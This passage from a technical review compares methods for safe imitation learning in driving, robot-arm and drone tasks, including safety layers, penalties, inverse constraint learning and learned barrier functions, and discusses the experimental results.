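Geiger and Straehle prove that if the layer is added only after training, the gap can grow in proportion to εT² until it reaches the order of Tc, the maximum total cost over T steps. They also prove that the gap never exceeds 4εT²c/ν, where ν is the smallest share of time that the expert spends in any state it visits. The gap can also grow quadratically with behavioural cloning, for the same reason.

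The comparison depends on training with the layer reaching the same ε, which the proof doesn't establish. Geiger and Straehle warn that a safety layer can make GAIL's already unstable training less stable. The quadratic growth is also a worst case. If the car could easily return from the side strip, adding the layer late would do little harm.

Later experiments with robot arms suggest that the harm depends on how the layer corrects an action. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) added filters to policies that had learned from human demonstrations without a discriminator. The arm had to move objects while a ball crossed the table. Without a filter, it completed an average of 91% of trials across three tasks, but it wasn't safe. A filter that steered the arm away from the ball reduced the completion rate to 4%. With a filter that only slowed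 or stopped the arm along its planned path, the rate was 69%, or 72% when the filter allowed gentle contact. Braking keeps the arm in positions that the demonstrations cover. They also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so that stopping the arm would not give the policy unfamiliar inputs.

### FAGIL, GAIL and RAIL on a highway

Geiger and Straehle compared FAGIL against a penalty on drone recordings of highway traffic. Of about 1,500 trajectories, each about 20 seconds long, they set aside 300 for testing and 100 for validation, and trained on the rest. In each simulation they replaced one car and let the others repeat their recorded movements. Average displacement is the distance between the simulated car and the recorded one, averaged over four seconds.

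| Method | Crash or off-road, normal distribution | Average displacement | Crash or off-road, flow | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 13% | 0.47 | 11% | 0.44 |
| RAIL (penalty) | 22% | 0.48 | 11% | 0.53 |
| GAIL, layer added after training | 0% | 0.60 | 0% | 0.59 |
| FAGIL-E | 0% | 0.59 | 0% | 0.58 |
| FAGIL-L | 0% | 0.60 | 0% | 0.57 |

The penalty did not help in either case, although it had reduced collisions and off-road driving in the 2019 experiments by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. Geiger and Straehle suggest that RAIL's high rate may be partly due to their small dataset. A penalty's effect also depends on its weight, so a better-tuned RAIL might have done better. With 300 test trajectories, the gap between 13% and 22% is probably too large to be due to the choice of test cases alone, but the results of adversarial training can also vary from run to run.

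By themselves, zero crashes in 300 trials would be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 1%, so the proof is stronger evidence that FAGIL-L is safe. The experiment shows that the method runs on real traffic data and leaves the car enough freedom to drive. It doesn't test whether the guarantee holds when the model is wrong, because the simulator moved the car with the same equations that the safety check used.

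Restricting the actions to safe ones made the imitation worse. With a normal distribution, FAGIL-E's average displacement was about a quarter higher than GAIL's, and its displacement at the end of the four seconds was 1.70, compared with 1.32 for GAIL. Real drivers sometimes leave gaps that would be too small if the vehicle ahead behaved in the most dangerous way possible, and FAGIL cannot copy that behavior.

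Training with the layer worked only slightly better than adding it afterwards. Geiger and Straehle see the difference as slight support for their theorem but concede that it is small. Four seconds may be too short for errors to build up, and most highway mistakes are easier to recover from than being stuck on a side strip.

### Penalties and projections in 2026

Two papers from 2026 also compare penalties with methods that correct the actions directly. Neither uses a discriminator.

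Cao and Borrelli's racing experiment applies safety corrections during training, then runs the network without a filter. The expert, a planning program, drives a simulated car fast enough to break the constraints in 26% of episodes. During training, a filter finds the nearest action after which the car could still brake and steer back to the centre of the track. Interleaved training follows each imitation step with up to eight steps towards these safe actions. The penalty method instead takes one combined step, with the squared distance from the safe action added to the imitation loss.

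| Safety weight | Episodes with a violation, penalty | Episodes with a violation, interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| 10 | 20.7% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 18.9% | 1.7% |

Without a safety term, 15.3% of episodes had a violation. Interleaving did worse than the penalty at weights of 0.1 and 1, where its safety steps were too small to finish the corrections in time. At higher weights, interleaving needed no fine tuning, whereas a heavier penalty made the car slower and less safe.

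Extra computation explains part of the difference. When Cao and Borrelli gave the penalty method as many steps as interleaving, at a weight of 10, its violations fell from 20.7% to 5.7%. The data explains another part, because the car collects new training examples as it drives. A new network trained by plain imitation on examples from an interleaved run had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% when the examples came from a plain imitation run.

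A network that imitated corrected demonstrations, with the expert's unsafe actions replaced, still had violations in 6.7% of episodes. Running the filter live on the expert removed every violation and added only about 0.05 seconds to a 5.17-second lap. Interleaving does not guarantee zero violations on the track, and Cao and Borrelli still recommend a live filter as a fallback.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* keeps its safety layer active during and after training. The designer first proves that a simple controller can hold the system in a small region, such as the states near a steady hover. A second policy, the backup, learns to return to that region quickly without breaking a constraint. At every step, the layer simulates the backup from the current state and, among the actions that keep a safe return possible, finds the one closest to the proposed action. The backup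 needs no proof because the simulation tests it each time.

The paper compares this layer with fixed penalties of 1 and 1,000 for each violating step. One task is to steer a simple vehicle along a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, in a lane that allows only 1.8 metres. The other is to fly a four-rotor drone through a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. In both tasks, following the target exactly would break the constraint, as copying a careless expert would. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

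| Method | Safe episodes, vehicle | Sideways error | Safe episodes, quadrotor | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Safety layer | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The policy trained with the large penalty came very close to satisfying the constraint by staying well away from the limit. Its worst violation on the quadrotor was 4 millimetres, but its tracking errors were about twice those of the safety layer. These results fit both Massiani and colleagues' theorem and the warning that large penalties can make policies too cautious. The multiplier and CPO, both with a cost limit of zero, failed in many episodes.

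The researchers also attached the layer to a quadrotor policy trained without it. This kept every episode safe, but training with the layer reduced the tracking errors by 41% to 45%. This is a much larger benefit than FAGIL had on the highway, perhaps because the quadrotor's target runs straight into the constraint and the layer has to intervene often. When they removed the layer from the policy that had trained with it, the quadrotor broke through the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, because the policy had learned to rely on the layer instead of avoiding the ceiling itself.

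*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same dependence. It trains robot policies with the filter they will have when deployed, so that they learn tactics that avoid triggering it.

### What the guarantee costs

A penalty needs only a program that detects violations, but these safety layers also need a model that predicts what each action will lead to. FAGIL can treat errors in its model as part of the other drivers' worst-case behaviour, but it then approves fewer actions. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) point out in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* that most such methods also assume access to the exact state, which a policy that receives only camera images doesn't have. For such policies, they train a classifier on successful and failed runs to recognise safe states, and add a weighted safety term to the imitation loss.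 This brings back a penalty weight and gives up the guarantee.

FAGIL's grid also limits the number of action dimensions. Dividing two accelerations into ten intervals each makes 100 boxes, but doing the same for a robot arm with six joints would make a million. Even with two dimensions, computing one set of safe actions took about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, the 25 million steps that GAIL needed on some tasks would take more than a year, although Geiger and Straehle expect parallel computation to be much faster.

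Layers that avoid a grid are quicker. The quadrotor's layer handles four controls and ten state variables and makes a decision in 0.6 milliseconds. Adding two walls alongside the ceiling nearly tripled the number of inequalities the layer had to satisfy but increased the decision time by only about a third. Training still took almost 13 hours on one graphics processor, after 40 minutes for the backup.

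Worst-case reasoning also makes a policy cautious. If FAGIL had to account for vehicles deliberately ramming the car from behind, most starting positions could count as unsafe. Geiger and Straehle therefore removed other vehicles from the simulation once they were behind the car, reasoning that it would not be to blame for a rear collision. They suggest assuming that other drivers follow traffic rules, which would permit more actions but weaken the guarantee.

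Some of the caution comes from the backup rather than the constraint. In the lane-keeping task, a simple hand-designed backup kept every episode safe with a sideways error of 0.97 metres, and the learned backup reduced the error to 0.53 metres. A better backup makes more actions safe, so the policy can go closer to the limit.

When a system is too large for exact methods, a neural network can learn the filter. *FAITH* (2026) trains such a network together with the task policy and adds no safety term to the task reward. Its safety proof applies to an ideal filter that the network only approximates, so it doesn't cover the controller that actually runs.

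## Constraints inferred from the demonstrations

A safety layer can block forbidden actions only if someone has defined them, and sometimes nobody can. A designer may know that good drivers keep their distance from a lorry but have no formula for the distance, or may forget a rule that human drivers follow without thinking. Shao and colleagues could copy a cost limit from their expert because they could measure the cost. Here the cost function itself is unknown, so the learner has to infer it from the demonstrations.

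An expert who always drives in the left lane of a two-lane road may do so because the right lane is closed to cars or simply because they prefer the left. The recordings are identical in both cases. But if a van blocks the left lane, the car should wait if the right lane is closed and go round the van if the expert just prefers the left.

### What a reward-seeking policy would have done

Most methods infer more about the constraints by assuming that the task's reward is known. Suppose the reward depends only on travel time and the right lane is faster. A policy that maximises this reward would use the right lane, but the expert did not, so the algorithm infers that a constraint kept the expert out and assigns the right lane a cost. This search for a cost function that explains why the expert gave up reward is called inverse constraint learning.

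Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, take the reward as given because behaviour alone rarely shows whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. The given reward has to be correct, though. If the expert prefers the left lane for its view and the reward omits this preference, the algorithm will wrongly infer a constraint against driving in the other lanes.

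Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe the search as a game. With J_r and J_c for the expected total reward and cost, it is

minimise over π, maximise over c and μ ≥ 0: J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) + μ(J_c(π) − J_c(π_E))

Their algorithm works in rounds.

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while costing no more than the expert under the current cost function c.
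2. Compare all the policies trained so far with the expert, and choose the c that makes them look most costly relative to the expert. A regularisation term keeps c from changing too abruptly.
3. Return to the first step with the new c.

The cost function plays the same role as the discriminator in GAIL. Here, though, the policy only has to be at least as safe as the expert, rather than match it, and it may get more reward.

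Kim and colleagues prove that at least one cost function found this way leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. The policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks to zero with more rounds. This guarantee covers the policy on that task, not the cost function. If two cost functions differ only in states that the expert never visits, it may be impossible to choose between them from the demonstrations.

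Even a perfectly learned constraint would forbid more than the failures themselves. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds on a proof that ideal constraint learning, given either several tasks or an expert who randomises as much as possible, recovers every state outside the viability kernel, meaning every state from which failure is unavoidable. A good driver avoids both hitting a wall and being 20 metres from it at 20 metres per second, when the car can no longer stop in time. The learned constraint therefore depends on the expert's brakes, and would be too lenient for a car with weaker ones.

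### One task or ten

When the demonstrations cover only one task, the algorithm tends to forbid far too much. Kim and colleagues explain this using a policy with an entropy bonus, which leads it to visit every reachable state occasionally. The cost function best separates this policy from the expert by penalising every state the expert never visited, whether or not it is dangerous. Such a constraint may do no harm on the original task, but it can make a new task impossible.

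A second task adds information because it gives the expert a reason to go elsewhere. If the second task is to reach an exit on the right and the expert crosses the right lane to get there, the lane cannot be forbidden. If the expert makes a long detour instead, the lane is much more likely to be forbidden.

In their 2023 experiments, Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had its goal in a different cell of the rightmost column of a 10-by-10 grid. The table shows the number of cells in which the learned constraints placed a wall.

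| Constraint learned from | Walls found, of 36 | Free cells wrongly blocked, of 64 | Goals blocked, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 36 | 15 | 7 |
| Ten tasks separately, then averaged | 36 | 16 | 6 |
| Ten tasks separately, then the highest cost | 36 | 33 | 10 |
| Ten tasks together | 36 | 0 | 0 |

Learning from all ten tasks together worked because a single cost function had to fit every expert. Learning a cost function for each task and combining them afterwards did not help, since each one had blocked cells that its expert had no reason to visit.

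Ten tasks are far fewer than the theory requires to determine the cost of every state-action pair. For that, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs, and each policy must give up some reward to meet the constraint. A grid of 100 cells with four actions would need 400 policies. They consider this goal too ambitious and prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The number of tasks needed for safety on average then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate cost functions.

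Restricting the candidate constraints also helps when there is only one task. When Kim and colleagues specified that the constraint was a speed limit and had the algorithm learn only its value, it recovered the true limit of 0.75 from a single task. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the algorithm no longer found the exact constraint, but the policy was still as safe as the noisy expert and received more reward.

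### From discriminator to penalty

Training a new policy for every candidate constraint takes a lot of computation. A cheaper method reuses GAIL's discriminator as the cost function. Gaurav and colleagues include such a method among their baselines, under the name GAIL-Constraint. Its reward is

r(s,a) = r₀(s,a) + log(1 − c(s,a))

where r₀ is the known task reward and c is a network output between 0 and 1. Since 1 − c is the discriminator's D, the penalty is the log D reward from GAIL added to a task reward. With an ideal discriminator, the penalty is 2.3 for a pair that the policy visits nine times as often as the expert, and infinite for a pair that the expert never visits.

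The penalty therefore measures how unfamiliar a behavior is, not how harmful it is, so log D could not distinguish braking from crashing in the van example. It would also penalize driving in the right lane, whatever the expert's reason for avoiding it.

Gaurav and colleagues used recordings of German motorway traffic to try to learn the gap that a car must keep at each speed. GAIL-Constraint assigned a high cost to some very large gaps, although a larger gap is safer. At about 40 metres per second it required a gap of 160 to 180 metres, compared with 125 to 150 metres for their own method. On a second set of recordings, of lane changes, the constraint it learned ruled out some of what the expert drivers had done. Nobody knows the true constraint for either set, so the learned constraints can only be judged on how plausible they are.

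On four small tasks with a known constraint, the mean squared error of the learned cost function was between 0.12 and 0.31 for GAIL-Constraint and between 0.02 and 0.08 for the paper's own method. Yet GAIL-Constraint imitated the expert fairly well on three of the four tasks. A designer who checks only the policy's behaviour could easily miss that the learned constraint is wrong until someone uses it for another task.

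Their own method prevents one of these errors directly. It raises the cost of earlier policies but adds a heavy penalty whenever the expert's average cost exceeds a limit β:

loss = −J_c(earlier policies) + 15 max(0, J_c(π_E) − β)

This protects what the expert did. It gives no such protection to safe behaviour that the expert never showed.

### SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also penalise unfamiliar states, but they change how the penalty and the task reward combine. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a discriminator φ(s) to estimate the probability that a state belongs to the expert's set, and uses log φ(s) as the penalty. The reward in each state is in effect

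R(s,a) = φ(s) r(s,a) + (1 − φ(s)) log φ(s)

In SafeQIL's formula, the penalty replaces the task reward as a state becomes less familiar. Suppose a state has φ = 0.1 and a task reward of 10. GAIL-Constraint adds the penalty to the reward, which gives 10 − 2.3 = 7.7, so the policy would still be drawn to that state. SafeQIL's formula gives 1 − 2.07 = −1.07.

A borderline state can still look attractive. With φ = 0.5 and the same task reward, R is 4.65. SafeQIL therefore also limits the Q-value, which is the estimated total reward after taking an action in a state. For each state in the policy's own experience, the program looks up a similar demonstrated state and computes

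Q̂ = r* + γQ(s′*, a′*)

from the reward, next state and next action recorded there. It then adds (max(Q, Q̂) − Q̂)² to the training loss, weighted by 1 − φ(s). An unfamiliar state thus incurs a loss whenever it looks more promising than its demonstrated counterpart. (The printed formula picks the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. This is presumably a slip.)

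Each update has four steps.

1. Draw one batch from the policy's past experience and one from the demonstrations.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the two apart.
3. Update the Q-values with the mixed reward, the limit, and an extra term that fits them to the demonstrations.
4. Make actions with high Q-values more likely, using soft actor-critic (SAC).

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety Gymnasium tasks, all without violations. They compared SafeQIL with SAC-GAIL, which imitates without using the task reward, and with VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints. Plain SAC maximises the task reward and ignores safety. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average cost per episode.

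| Method | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −0.6 / 57.2 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 0.8 / 88.0 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −9.1 / 55.8 |
| SAC | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |
| Human | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |

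SafeQIL had a lower cost than SAC-GAIL and plain SAC on every task. It also beat ICRL, a 2021 method that learns which state-action pairs to forbid, in both settings tested. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but its reward collapsed on the two car tasks.

SafeQIL performed poorly compared with the human. Its average cost was above the usual limit of 25 on all four tasks, although its demonstrations contained no violations, and its reward was negative on both car tasks. Some of the differences are also uncertain because each method had only three training runs. On CarButton1, for example, SafeQIL's cost of 70 had a standard deviation of 73.

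In tests on PointGoal1, the penalty mattered more than the limit on Q-values. Removing the penalty raised the average cost from 34 to 45. Removing the limit lowered the average cost from 34 to 29, but the cost varied much more between runs.

Almost every method became less reliable when Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations from 40 to 320. They suspect that the human's style drifted between recording sessions, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. Kim and colleagues benefited from varied demonstrations because each new task had its own reward, which explained why the expert behaved differently. Papadopoulos and Vouros's extra demonstrations all covered the same task, so a change in reward could not explain the differences in behavior.

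### Discriminative barrier functions

A discriminator that compares single states has no notion of heading for trouble. Control theory has a tool for this, the control barrier function. It is a function h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and for which some action always satisfies

h(s′) − h(s) ≥ −α(h(s))

where s′ is the next state and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(h) = κh, the condition becomes h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ)h(s). If κ = 0.1, a car with a margin of 10 metres may lose at most 1 metre of it in the next step, and a car with a margin of 1 metre at most 10 centimetres. The margin never reaches zero. If h is already negative, the same condition makes it rise back towards zero.

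Engineers normally derive h from a known model and use it as a safety layer. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn it inside adversarial imitation instead, from demonstrations that record states but not actions. Their discriminator scores each transition by how comfortably it meets the barrier condition:

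q(s,s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s))

Training looks for the h that maximises

E_E[q] − E_π[q] + 5(E_E[max(0, δ + h)] + E_π[max(0, δ − h)]) − 10 × (gradient penalty)

Here E_E and E_π are averages over the expert's data and the learner's. The first two terms give the expert's transitions high scores and the learner's low ones. The bracket pushes h up on the expert's states and down on the learner's, with a margin δ. The gradient penalty keeps q from changing too steeply. The policy then trains on a reward computed from q, and the next round begins.

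This uses the form of a barrier condition but does not enforce it. In the version based on AIRL, the reward is q itself, and with α(h) = κh it splits into

q = [γh(s′) − h(s)] + (1 − γ)h(s′) + κh(s)

The part in square brackets is a potential-based shaping term, which cannot change the best policy. The remainder rewards being in states with a high h. A policy that maximises the total can cross a region where h is negative if it collects enough positive h afterwards, whereas a safety layer would block the first step that breaks the condition.

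### Collisions in the maze and in the laboratory

Vishwakarma and colleagues added the barrier form to GAIL, AIRL and MPAIL, and tested each on a simulated car that had to reach a goal in a maze. MPAIL plans several steps ahead with a model of the car instead of training a policy network. The maze's walls moved during training, and the test maze had an extra wall that the car had not encountered. The figures are averages over five training runs.

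| Method | Collisions, original | Collisions, barrier form | Task reward, original | Task reward, barrier form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | 0% | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| AIRL | 0% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| MPAIL | 12.3% | 0% | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The barrier form eliminated collisions for GAIL and MPAIL, though it somewhat reduced MPAIL's reward. Plain AIRL already had no collisions, and during training it earned more reward and had fewer violations than the barrier version. Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute this to AIRL's reward formula, which they consider inherently conservative. But MPAIL uses the same formula and still collided in 12.3% of runs without the barrier, so the formula cannot be the whole explanation.

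They also drove a real one-tenth-scale car past obstacles in four arrangements. The demonstrations came from an empty room, and training took place in simulation. Each method had 20 trials.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 | 10 |
| MPAIL | 0 | 6 |
| GAIL, barrier form | 1 | 0 |
| MPAIL, barrier form | 13 | 0 |

The planner with the barrier form was the only method that was both safe and useful. However, zero collisions in 20 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The test also did not include AIRL, the strongest baseline in simulation.

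It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the barrier condition, because the barrier versions also used a different loss function and different learning rates. The barrier version of MPAIL also kept a store of old rollouts that the original lacked, which should help by itself. Although no one wrote a collision penalty, one of the inputs chosen for the discriminator detects collisions. The discriminator received the car's position and whether an obstacle occupied the spot beneath the car, so it only had to learn that this spot was always empty for the expert.

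### Labelling the learner's states unsafe

Barrier training treats every expert state as safe and every learner state as unsafe. This is a fair approximation early on, because an untrained car hits walls constantly, but it becomes less accurate as the learner improves. Suppose the expert spends a share e of its time in some state and the learner spends a share p. While the value of h at that state is within the margin δ of zero, the bracketed term in the objective pushes h up or down there in proportion to e − p.

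| Situation | e | p | Push on h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner hits a wall | 0 | 5% | Down, correctly |
| The learner takes a safe route that the expert never used | 0 | 5% | Down, wrongly |
| The learner copies the expert exactly | 5% | 5% | None |
| The learner favours one of the expert's two routes | 50% | 80% | Down, wrongly |

The sign of h therefore reflects whether the expert or the learner visits a state more often. This indicates safety only when the behaviour that distinguishes the learner from the expert is dangerous. The left-lane expert is an example of the second row. When the learner tries the right lane, h falls there, even if everyone is allowed to use that lane. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can suppress safe behaviour when the demonstrations cover few of the possible strategies.

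The paper's measurements also fit this account. In the maze, the discriminator's scores stayed between −0.5 and 0, and its scores for the learner moved towards 0 as the learner improved. The barrier condition, taken literally, requires a transition to score at least 0, so most of the learner's driving still counted as a violation even after it had become much safer.

Gaurav and colleagues describe the same conflict in their own method. When the learner starts to behave like the expert, training pushes the cost of the same states both up and down, which slows learning. They estimate how typical each of the learner's trajectories is of the expert and give the typical ones little or no weight. This brought a minor improvement. Storing old rollouts also helps, because walls that the learner no longer hits keep their low h and the expert's route makes up a smaller share of the learner's data.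 Neither remedy prevents a safe route that the expert never took from getting a low h.

Yang and Sibai allow for some overlap between the learner's states and the expert's by setting a threshold. They train a constraint network to output 1 on the learner's states and −1 on the expert's. For a state that both visit, the best output is (p − e)/(p + e), where p and e are the numbers of visits by the learner and the expert. On two of their four simulated systems, a state counts as unsafe only if the output is at least 0.6, so the learner has to visit it at least four times as often as the expert. They then use these labels to train a barrier function, which filters actions as a safety layer does. It outperformed two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations and performed almost as well as one trained with the true labels.

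This method needs a model of the system and a reference controller that represents what the expert would do if safety were no concern. If the expert departs from that controller for any other reason, such as disliking the right lane, the method treats the avoided states as unsafe.

### Learning without a discriminator

In 2025, Papadopoulos and Vouros introduced SCOPIL, which does not require labelling states. It maximises the task reward under an imitation constraint, which requires that the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrated pairs, minus an entropy term, not exceed δ. They derive the method by treating control as probabilistic inference, where satisfying the constraints is one of the events the policy should make more likely.

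Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SCOPIL on a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole. The ball had to stay above a line and out of a circle, but SCOPIL received only 40 demonstration games and the task reward. It broke a rule 0.087 times per game on average, compared with 1.54 for ICRL and 1.99 for plain SAC, which ignored the rules. ICRL often rolled the ball straight through the circle. Papadopoulos and Vouros explain that some demonstrations passed the circle on the left and others on the right, and that ICRL's classifier steered the policy between the two. On a harder board with seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL's average rose to 1.71 violations per game.

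All these games began from positions in the demonstrations, which suits a method that constrains the policy only in demonstrated states. If a van blocks the left lane and no demonstration contains a blocked lane, SCOPIL's constraint does not directly affect what the car does next.

Examples of bad behaviour can clarify constraints that good examples leave ambiguous. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts from a large set of recordings of mixed safety and a small set that people marked as undesirable, such as drives that ran a red light. It trains a cost function to give the marked recordings a higher total cost than the others. The policy then imitates the mixed set, without any practice in the environment, while a multiplier keeps its learned cost below a limit. SafeDICE, an earlier method for the same setting, assumes that every recording is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe,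 whereas OSIL allows anything in between. Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL outperformed the best earlier method on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8. In the lane example, a few marked drives in the right lane would be evidence that driving there is prohibited, which no number of left-lane drives could provide.
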